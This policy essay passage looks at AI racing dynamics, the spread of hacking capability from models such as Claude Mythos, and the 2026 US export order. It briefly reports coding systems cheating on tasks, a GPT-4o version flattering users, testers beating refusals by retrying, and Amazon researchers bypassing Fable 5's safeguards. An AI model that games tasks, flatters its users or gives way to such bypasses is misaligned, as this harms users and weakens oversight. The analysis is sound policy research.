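Both firms must also trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that firms that stop can never restart. If every firm sees immediately when another stops, all of them stop by some point, however many there are. But if two firms learn of each other's decisions late, and each thinks the other is too likely never to stop, they race until disaster strikes. More competitors would presumably require more trust. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all of them are willing is 81 percent with two rivals and 39 percent with nine. Rendall and colleagues likewise worry that the least cautious state could determine the outcome for all.

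Models of the race between the United States and China usually have only two players. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperation. Cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AI breakthroughs might produce, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse, which is surprising for repeated rounds because repetition often makes cooperation easier.

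The countries in Root's model have reason to cooperate only when the model includes risks that build up for both of them, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. Their cooperation would support non-proliferation, so ending the race this way would tend to reduce the number of developers. Abraham and colleagues likewise find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, although the countries might still race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the advantage is large. It assigns a country a payoff of 3 if neither side races and the same payoff if that country races alone, because haste makes the technology more dangerous. A country with those payoffs would gain nothing by breaking a mutual halt.

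### How people and language models race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied 338 people who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half steps for a higher payment. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but might then lose everything. The chance of that loss grew with the winner's share of unsafe choices. If every choice was unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

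Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. When the players were level and a player had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe reply were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had made an unsafe move. Players tended to respond safely to safe opponents.

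The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, the one who was behind was more likely to choose unsafely, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for each player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen unsafely against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Because each player had exactly one rival, the experiment can't show whether more rivals would make people less careful. That might depend on whether players copied the majority or the most reckless player.

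*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the same game and extended it to three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose unsafely in 16 percent of its decisions with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano, another small OpenAI model, did so in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate of unsafe choices rose steadily with the number of companies. However, adding companies also changed the payments and lengthened the instructions, so these results don't isolate the effect of having more competitors.

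It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent. Telling a model that its company's executive was bold instead of cautious raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any change in the number of companies.

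### Corner-cutting at real companies

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that competition is already making companies cut corners. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. By 2025 they were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change, but if they explained all of it, companies should have been fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding systems from several companies cheated on programming tasks.

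Security has lagged too. Brundage cites RAND's finding that the leading companies were years away from reliable protection against skilled state hackers, though they expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. In their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said they might relax their safeguards if others did, which corresponds to the experiment's strategy of starting safe and then copying the opponent.

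This evidence fits the models, but it does not isolate the effect of competition. Potential profits also grew enormously between 2023 and 2025, and a monopolist might have hurried to collect them too. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, doubts that speed is the main problem. She argues that a long period in which states are unsure of one another's abilities is more dangerous, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Her argument depends on openness, which fierce competition tends to discourage.

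The opposing view is that rivals also compete on safety, as Amodei hopes they will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition need not reduce safety, because legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the incentives. Defence ministries are better placed than most customers to reward safe products. They can test a system for months and refuse to buy it, and commanders don't want drones that attack their own forces. But ministries would still struggle to detect a fault that appears only in a real war.

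Restraint by one firm can also spread. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when a firm credibly commits to safety. Gan finds that this depends on the number of competitors. When one of *N* equal laboratories slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory would keep without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two laboratories, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be worth more than three times as much, and with five, more than fifteen times. Restraint therefore spreads more easily in a small group, which is a point in favour of having few developers. Several heads of leading companies have said that they would slow down if everyone else did, so the obstacle may be a lack of proof that others have slowed down, more than unwillingness.

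### Whether states' security systems fit the models

Most of these models give a large reward to whoever finishes first. The 2013 model is the most extreme, because only one team's AI ever matters. That could describe a race to superintelligence if winning gives a decisive strategic advantage, but it describes most security systems poorly. Cyber defence, for example, is ongoing, and a country whose AI repairs software six months later than the best system would is still safer than a country with no such AI.

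States can also reduce the harm they would suffer from losing the race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States focus on resilience and on countering an enemy's AI weapons instead of trying to win. In the 2013 model, this would lower *e*, and everybody would take more care. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects AI to leave nuclear deterrence intact. If so, a nuclear power that came second would still be very hard to conquer, though states without nuclear weapons would not have this protection.

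But governments act on what they fear, and Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Hostile states could even prefer a disaster to an enemy's victory, which would put *e* above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model. Firms that compete for customers are unlikely to feel that way about each other.

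The models also assume that a single disaster harms everyone. Each developer therefore bears only part of the danger it creates, which is why an extra competitor is so harmful. In Gan's model, if each of three racing laboratories took full account of the hazard from its own research, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75 to 33 percent, even though they would still be competing for the prize. Many military failures are closer to that case. If an AI targeting system fires on its own side, the army that rushed it into service suffers most, however many other armies have one. Armies have less incentive to be careful when the victims are foreign civilians.

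Other military dangers come from interactions between systems, which the race models ignore. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which two sides' automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. This could happen even if both developers were careful. The number of states may matter more here than in a race, because going from two states to five raises the number of pairs that could clash from one to ten.

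Finally, an extra developer adds pressure only if it is close to the front. In the 2013 model, when everyone's capability is known, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams, so a distant third does not affect it. A middle power with 1 percent of the world's compute does not make OpenAI or Anthropic hurry. This is a problem for people who want a balance of power, because a rival strong enough to resist the leader is also strong enough to make it rush. A country that adapts existing models to protect its own networks avoids this problem because it does not threaten to finish first.

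## Whether wider development spreads dangerous capabilities

A developer too far behind to affect the race can still spread dangerous capabilities. A model six months behind the frontier can help a criminal break into a hospital's network, and better models don't protect the hospital unless somebody uses them to defend it.

Capabilities can spread in four ways. Another developer can train a comparable model, a thief can steal an existing model's weights, a company can publish its model's weights, or a developer can distil a new model from a stronger one's answers.

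### Training and theft

Of the ways dangerous capabilities can spread, independent training depends most directly on the number of developers. The British government's AI Security Institute thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A company that only wants to sell a better programming assistant may therefore end up with a model that is good at hacking. Each new frontier developer is one more organisation that decides who may use such a model and which requests to block.

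Keeping the number of developers small would probably delay the spread of dangerous capabilities rather than prevent it. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. If a model able to help a novice attack a power grid cost $1 billion to train, and that cost fell by two-thirds a year, training one would cost about $37 million after three years and $4 million after five, which many more organisations could afford.

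Theft also becomes more likely as the number of frontier developers grows, because a thief needs to steal from only one of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each developer has an independent 5 percent chance per year of having its best model's weights stolen. With *n* developers, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Number of developers | Chance of a theft within one year | Chance within five years |
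|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 53.7% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 92.3% |

On these figures, a single project is much safer only if it is no more likely to suffer a theft than each company it replaced. It loses its advantage over three developers once its own yearly risk passes 14.3 percent. The risk could rise that high because, as Hadshar and Davidson expect, a bigger prize draws stronger attackers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that key ideas about AI would leak even from a project guarded like Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. Weights may be easier to protect, since a security team can watch for anyone copying such large files, while a scientist can carry an idea out of the building unnoticed.

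Real developers also differ in how well they guard against theft. If nine of them each have a yearly risk of 2 percent and a tenth has a risk of 20 percent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 33 percent. Closing the tenth developer would lower that to 17 percent, and making it as secure as the others would lower it to 18 percent. A security standard for all developers would thus reduce the risk nearly as much as removing the least secure one, provided that some government could enforce it.

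### Open release and distillation

A thief, especially a state, may keep stolen weights secret, but a company that publishes its weights gives them to everyone. One capable developer is enough to spread weights this way, so the number of developers matters less than whether any of them publishes. Merging the American laboratories, for example, would not affect what Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai publish in China. But a larger group is more likely to include a developer that publishes.

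AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why publishing a model's weights is so hard to undo. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block dangerous answers and ban customers, but it can do none of this for a copy on somebody else's computer. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users with the weights can often reverse that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals just by trying again a few times.

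Open models can also be much cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either of two older Claude models, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network as the others, but at that price an attacker can afford many attempts.

Distillation requires only a stronger model's answers, so how easy it is depends on how many companies sell access and how well they screen their customers. A lone developer could turn suspicious customers away, but if several companies sell access, those customers can go to the one that screens least. Anthropic redirects some distillation requests made to Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026, to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This protects Anthropic's best answers but does not stop customers from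 distilling its competitors' models.

A distilled model may not learn everything its teacher can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models wrote attacks that could run arbitrary code for about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 wrote no such attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If the models Kimi K3 learned from refused to write such attacks, it would have had few examples to copy.

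### Restricting access or preparing for misuse

Governments can try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading (non-proliferation) or prepare society to withstand their misuse (usually called resilience). Toner describes a non-proliferation strategy in which governments track advanced chips, developers lock down the weights of models that people could misuse, and safeguards make those models less helpful to attackers.

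Toner agrees that such models could cause catastrophic attacks but expects permanent non-proliferation to fail and to damage freedom. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with uranium as a physical bottleneck that made it partly enforceable. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training frontier models, but a much weaker one for running a small model that somebody has already downloaded.

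Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming available to anyone. During that time, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery from large attacks. To get more time, developers can delay the spread, for example by keeping new models private for some months, and researchers can forecast capabilities before they arrive. If preparations take 18 months and open models trail the frontier by six months, either researchers have to warn governments a year before the first dangerous model exists, or developers have to delay open models by another year.

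The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that many defences belong downstream of the model. A marketer and a fraudster can ask for the same persuasive email, which gives the model no way to distinguish them, but an email filter can check the sender and a browser can block a fake bank website. They also worry that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would create single points of failure. They expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave time to adapt. Toner is less sure of this, and writes that she would not like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she doubts that adaptation would help as much against AI that escapes human control.

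The choice between restriction and resilience depends partly on how many developers there are. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting what developers build and how it spreads becomes less feasible as their number grows, and that it blocks useful work as well as harmful work. A world with many developers therefore has to rely more on resilience. If there are only a few, restrictions could still gain time, and Anthropic tried to use them this way in 2026.

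### How long Anthropic's restraint lasted

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system famous for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

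AISI tested the model independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated company had no security staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test shows a threat to small, badly defended networks but is much weaker evidence of a threat to well-defended ones.

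Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) responds to sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating what its Mythos Preview model could do. It assesses finding software flaws separately from building attacks that exploit them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in building attacks, but the evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and Mythos Preview gave the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, only one minor flaw and four false alarms. Keeping the model private therefore withheld a scarce ability to build attacks, but attackers could already get some help from open models in finding flaws.

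Other developers caught up at very different speeds, depending on whether their models were closed or open.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Result on AISI's simulated networks | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 | About 50 organisations |
| By 30 April | GPT-5.5 | Finished it in 3 of 10 | The public, with safeguards |
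| July | Kimi K3 | Finished it in 1 of 10 | Anyone, once Moonshot released the weights |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Matched Claude Mythos 5 on three newer networks | Anyone with enough hardware |

A rival thus needed about three weeks to release something close to Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI models, noted on 30 April that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable and that it was already on general sale. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.5 matched only an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave to defenders was much better at building attacks. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5's safeguards pass risky questions about hacking to a weaker model.

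Open models took longer, and their arrival matters more because they have no enforceable safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from 8 December, describes the first open model to reach this level. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, a difference that could easily be luck. Each successful attack cost about $42, and Kimi did not refuse any task. Its weights came out almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months after Mythos 5. If distillation kept Kimi K3 from learning to build attacks, that protection lasted only a few months.

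Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. That estimate looks about right for open models but too long for OpenAI. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders time only because OpenAI also kept its weights private and put safeguards on its model. If another frontier company had published its weights in May, defenders would have had weeks instead of months.

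### Defenders inside and outside Project Glasswing

Anthropic used the time to give selected defenders the model first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The initial partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. The Financial Times reported that Samsung and NATO were among the new members, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

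The head start was most useful for widely shared software. When the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, a hospital in Peru can install the repair even if it has no access to Mythos. Epoch AI found that across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Some of that rise may come from defenders spending more on searching rather than from a better model, but either way they found the flaws before open models of comparable strength arrived.

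Flaws still have to be fixed once they are found, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking reports, informing the right people and repairing the software. By 2 June the partners had been doing this work for only eight weeks. Six months would be long enough to write and distribute a repair for a browser, but often too short for a water company whose pumps run on software that nobody has updated in ten years.

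Defenders without access were worse off. Glasswing has a couple of hundred members, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools. A ministry outside the programme benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but Microsoft does not examine the tax system that the ministry's contractors wrote. Repairs can even put users who update slowly in more danger, because attackers can turn a fix into an attack, as Epoch AI did with Firefox fixes using GLM-5.3. Glasswing could therefore make organisations less safe if they have neither the model nor the staff to install updates quickly.

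Membership did not guarantee access either, because the American export order in June cut off all foreign users of Mythos. After Washington lifted the order, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their cyber security and argues that they are stronger working together. They could, for instance, tell each other about flaws they find in systems they all use, or ask for access as a bloc.

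Open models give excluded defenders another option. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off OpenAI's stray agents in July. A ministry that could not get Mythos in April could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers in November without asking any foreign company or government. The ministry's attackers got the same model on the same day, so the ministry had no head start.

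It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gained more from this. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 had already reached the same level by then, and little had visibly changed. So many critical flaws were then disclosed, including one in the programming platform GitLab, that people called the month "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the claim but is now nervous about it. Defenders can repair a flaw once it is disclosed, so a record number of disclosures could mean that the defence is working. Lambert also notes that an attack needs more than a flaw. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox could steal files from a visitor's computer, but a criminal would still have to lure people to the right website.

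However, Lambert's argument is about a release in April, when many of the flaws Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview had not yet been fixed. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent months fixing software with the help of Mythos. The restriction that Lambert considers unnecessary may be part of the reason the damage since then has been modest.

In October, Anthropic moved to a more gradual system in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Existing Glasswing partners join the specialised level. This should let in many more defenders, but Anthropic, a US company, still decides whether a foreign power station qualifies.

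### Why biology is harder to defend

Anthropic also blocks some biology questions in Fable 5 for fear that the model could make biological weapons easier to develop, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). As with hacking, these controls work only while a company runs the model. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that once high-performance models run on local hardware, nobody can detect their misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or enforce safeguards on their answers.

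Defence is much slower in biology than in software. A company can send a software fix to a billion computers within days. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was extremely fast by past standards, and many poorer countries then waited another year for enough doses. If open models trailed the frontier in biology by the same four to seven months as in hacking, a vaccine programme that began when the frontier model appeared would still be running trials when a comparable open model came out. AISI warns that its measurements don't show the lag in other fields, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

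Forecasting could give governments more time to prepare. Toner thought in early 2025 that the warning had already come, because OpenAI had said its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. The preparations she suggests include vaccines that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly increase production, better monitoring for outbreaks and stocks of masks. Most of these take years. They also protect against natural epidemics, so governments have good reasons to pay for them however many AI developers there are.

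Biological attacks also take longer to prepare than cyberattacks. Someone who downloads a hacking model can start using it the same evening, but making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill that a model can't supply. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and refuse to produce dangerous sequences. Screening works equally well whether the customer got help from an American model, a Chinese model or a textbook, but it fails if one supplier doesn't do it.

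The case for restricting access is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking. A successful biological attack could be irreversible, defences take longer to build, and excluding most people weakens the defence less. Hundreds of thousands of organisations have to repair their own software, so a programme with 200 members leaves nearly all of them out. Far fewer laboratories and companies develop vaccines, and a programme of that size could include many of the most important ones. Their advantage would still last only until a developer published an equally good model.

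## Whether states can rely on AI that others control

The American order of June 2026 cut off all users from Anthropic's two newest models in one evening, including Project Glasswing's foreign members. Allied governments then had to consider how much their security could depend on AI that the US government can withdraw.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday afternoon, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models kept working.

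The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 look for software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reported that Amazon had shared its findings with the administration and that the White House worried about China's access to Mythos 5. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were sound, the order cut Britain and Canada off from a model while China still had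 access to the ability that had caused the alarm.

American observers disagreed about the government's motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration and could not tell whether the government was attacking Anthropic in particular or was extremely hawkish in general. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic, saying it had described its product as a munition so often that a government finally believed it.

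Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters in Ireland that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", but that it would be wrong to accept it without diversifying, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Carney, a former central banker, also compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk", a banking term for losses caused by relying on a model that fails. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety rules ahead of building its own capacity.

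Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first offer GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

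Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised US agencies early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about misuse, and compute for government testing. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. None of the published terms gave an allied government any say. When the controls ended, Glasswing's international members were still waiting for Mythos 5.

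### A switch in one government's hands

The US government needed only an order to stop Anthropic and a request to hold back OpenAI, so Carney's advice to diversify works only if some suppliers are outside American jurisdiction.

The case is much weaker evidence that Washington would use AI to coerce its friends. The administration demanded nothing from Canada or Britain, and Americans lost the models too. The shutdown also didn't test how much damage a cut-off can do. The public had had Fable 5 for three days, so a hospital could return to the model it had used the week before. Losing every American model, along with the cloud services that host a country's own software, would do more damage. The EU gets more than 70 percent of its cloud computing from outside, according to official figures that Nolan cites.

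Under the order, Washington could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans. This gave foreigners some protection, because Washington had a reason to settle quickly. Anthropic's later scheme of three access levels for security professionals requires the company to know more about who its customers are. If developers also verify nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners overnight without affecting American users. Such an order would harm the United States less, so the threat of it would be more credible.

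Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend on it less. Washington has been trying to get allies to depend on it more through Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for chip supply chains and advanced manufacturing. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel belong to it, and India joined in February 2026.

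### Four worlds for a middle power

How much a middle power should spend on avoiding this reliance depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy sorts possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the frontier premium, which is the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. The four resulting worlds are called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

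In the Chokepoint World scenario, AI advances quickly and a few American companies pull far ahead by using enormous amounts of compute, stopping others from distilling their models and keeping their research secret. Their systems have cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos, and American security agencies press for tight limits on who may use them. Allied governments might negotiate some access for their own agencies, but the public would get little. Winter-Levy thinks the best option for some middle powers would be to hold a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

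The other three worlds differ from the first in one or both variables. In Tiered Access, the gap is large but progress is slow. A government can still ration the best models, but a country in a lower tier falls behind gradually, so it has time to bargain for a higher tier or build its own industry. In Transform or Die, progress is fast and the gap is small, so almost everyone can get powerful AI. The advantage goes to the states that reorganise their armies, ministries and companies around it soonest, and a national model would be a poor use of money. In Adopt for Advantage, progress is slow and the gap is small, so a country can let its firms adopt AI at a steadier pace and switch suppliers when it likes.

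Late 2026 has features of more than one of these worlds. Progress is fast. In general ability, the best open model was about three months behind the leader, which is close to Transform or Die. In hacking, the months between Mythos Preview and the first open model to match it looked more like Chokepoint World, and Washington intervened during those months. Winter-Levy also warns that the two variables are linked, because training with more and more compute could both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. A government that treated the four worlds as equally likely would therefore probably underestimate the chance of the most dangerous one.

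Because nobody knows which world will emerge, Winter-Levy looks for strategies that work in most of them, and supply-chain leverage does best. Leicht and Ball (2026) favour adoption instead, arguing in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in integrating frontier AI into their governments and economies. Adoption raises a country's income in every world, but in Chokepoint World it also makes being cut off more harmful, because more hospitals, factories and army units would stop working properly.

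Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but it puts more weight on acting together, which it says can preserve a meaningful choice. Middle powers would combine their capacity, make binding commitments to buy from one another, concentrate on AI for industry, and keep their systems portable so that users can switch suppliers. They would work both inside and alongside Pax Silica. Portability is most useful when the frontier premium is small. In Chokepoint World, users would have no comparable system to switch to, and only the group's bargaining power would help.

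Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four options for middle powers: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one superpower, sharing sovereignty with other states, or hedging between suppliers. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to lead cooperation among middle powers. Britain already belongs to Pax Silica and buys American models. By leading such cooperation, it would be hedging and aligning at the same time, as most middle powers do.

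### What independence would cost

Few governments aim for complete independence. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. Each step along the spectrum removes one way a country could be cut off from AI but leaves others.

| What the state uses | What a foreign government could still withhold | How soon it would hurt |
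|---|---|---|
| A foreign model over the internet | The model | Immediately |
| An open-weight model in a foreign company's cloud | The servers | Immediately |
| An open-weight model in its own data centre | New versions and new chips | After months |
| Its own model in its own data centre | New chips | After a year or more |

Moving from the second row to the third gains a state a lot for modest spending, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one at the frontier. The last step costs the most. Anton Leicht has estimated that a group of allied democracies could build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's write-up of an interview with him for the Effective Altruism Forum. Canada's national AI strategy, which Carney launched eight days before the shutdown, is worth $2.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares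 Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. That is less than half of 1 percent of Leicht's figure, and it has to pay for a supercomputer and help for businesses as well.

The European Commission had presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June. It aims for about €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years and would triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. This averages $49 billion a year against Leicht's $125 billion, though the totals look similar, and it has to cover chips, data centres, cloud services and open-source software as well as AI models. Tripling capacity in that time requires growth of 17 to 25 percent a year. If the rest of the world grew at the same rate, the EU's share of global capacity would not change.

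Nolan also reports that the Commission has not decided how to fund the package and has left member states to enforce its public purchasing rules. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. Governments elsewhere have promised even less. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have dedicated money to sovereign computing, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026).

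Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questions whether Europe needs to race. If the best American models are only a few percentage points better, closing the gap may not justify the cost, and smaller models that run in smaller data centres might serve Europe well. This argument is plausible for a tax office but less convincing for cyber defence, where AISI's tests in the spring found much larger differences between models.

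Pooling compute, as Sergey Lagodinsky proposed, would share the cost among members but create a new dependence. Frontier training works best when many thousands of chips sit close together with very fast connections, so one member would probably host most of them and could cut off the others. A French-hosted cluster would still be safer for Germany than an American one if Germany trusts France more or has more ways to retaliate against it. The partners would also have to agree on whose companies win the contracts. Stanford FSI's policy memo *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that a "third stack", a complete set of chips, cloud services and models independent of both superpowers, would face collective-action problems of this kind and possibly American opposition.

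That opposition would matter because the pool would be full of American chips. Export controls would not stop the members from using machines they already owned, but they could prevent the next training run from being any bigger.

### Holding something the United States needs

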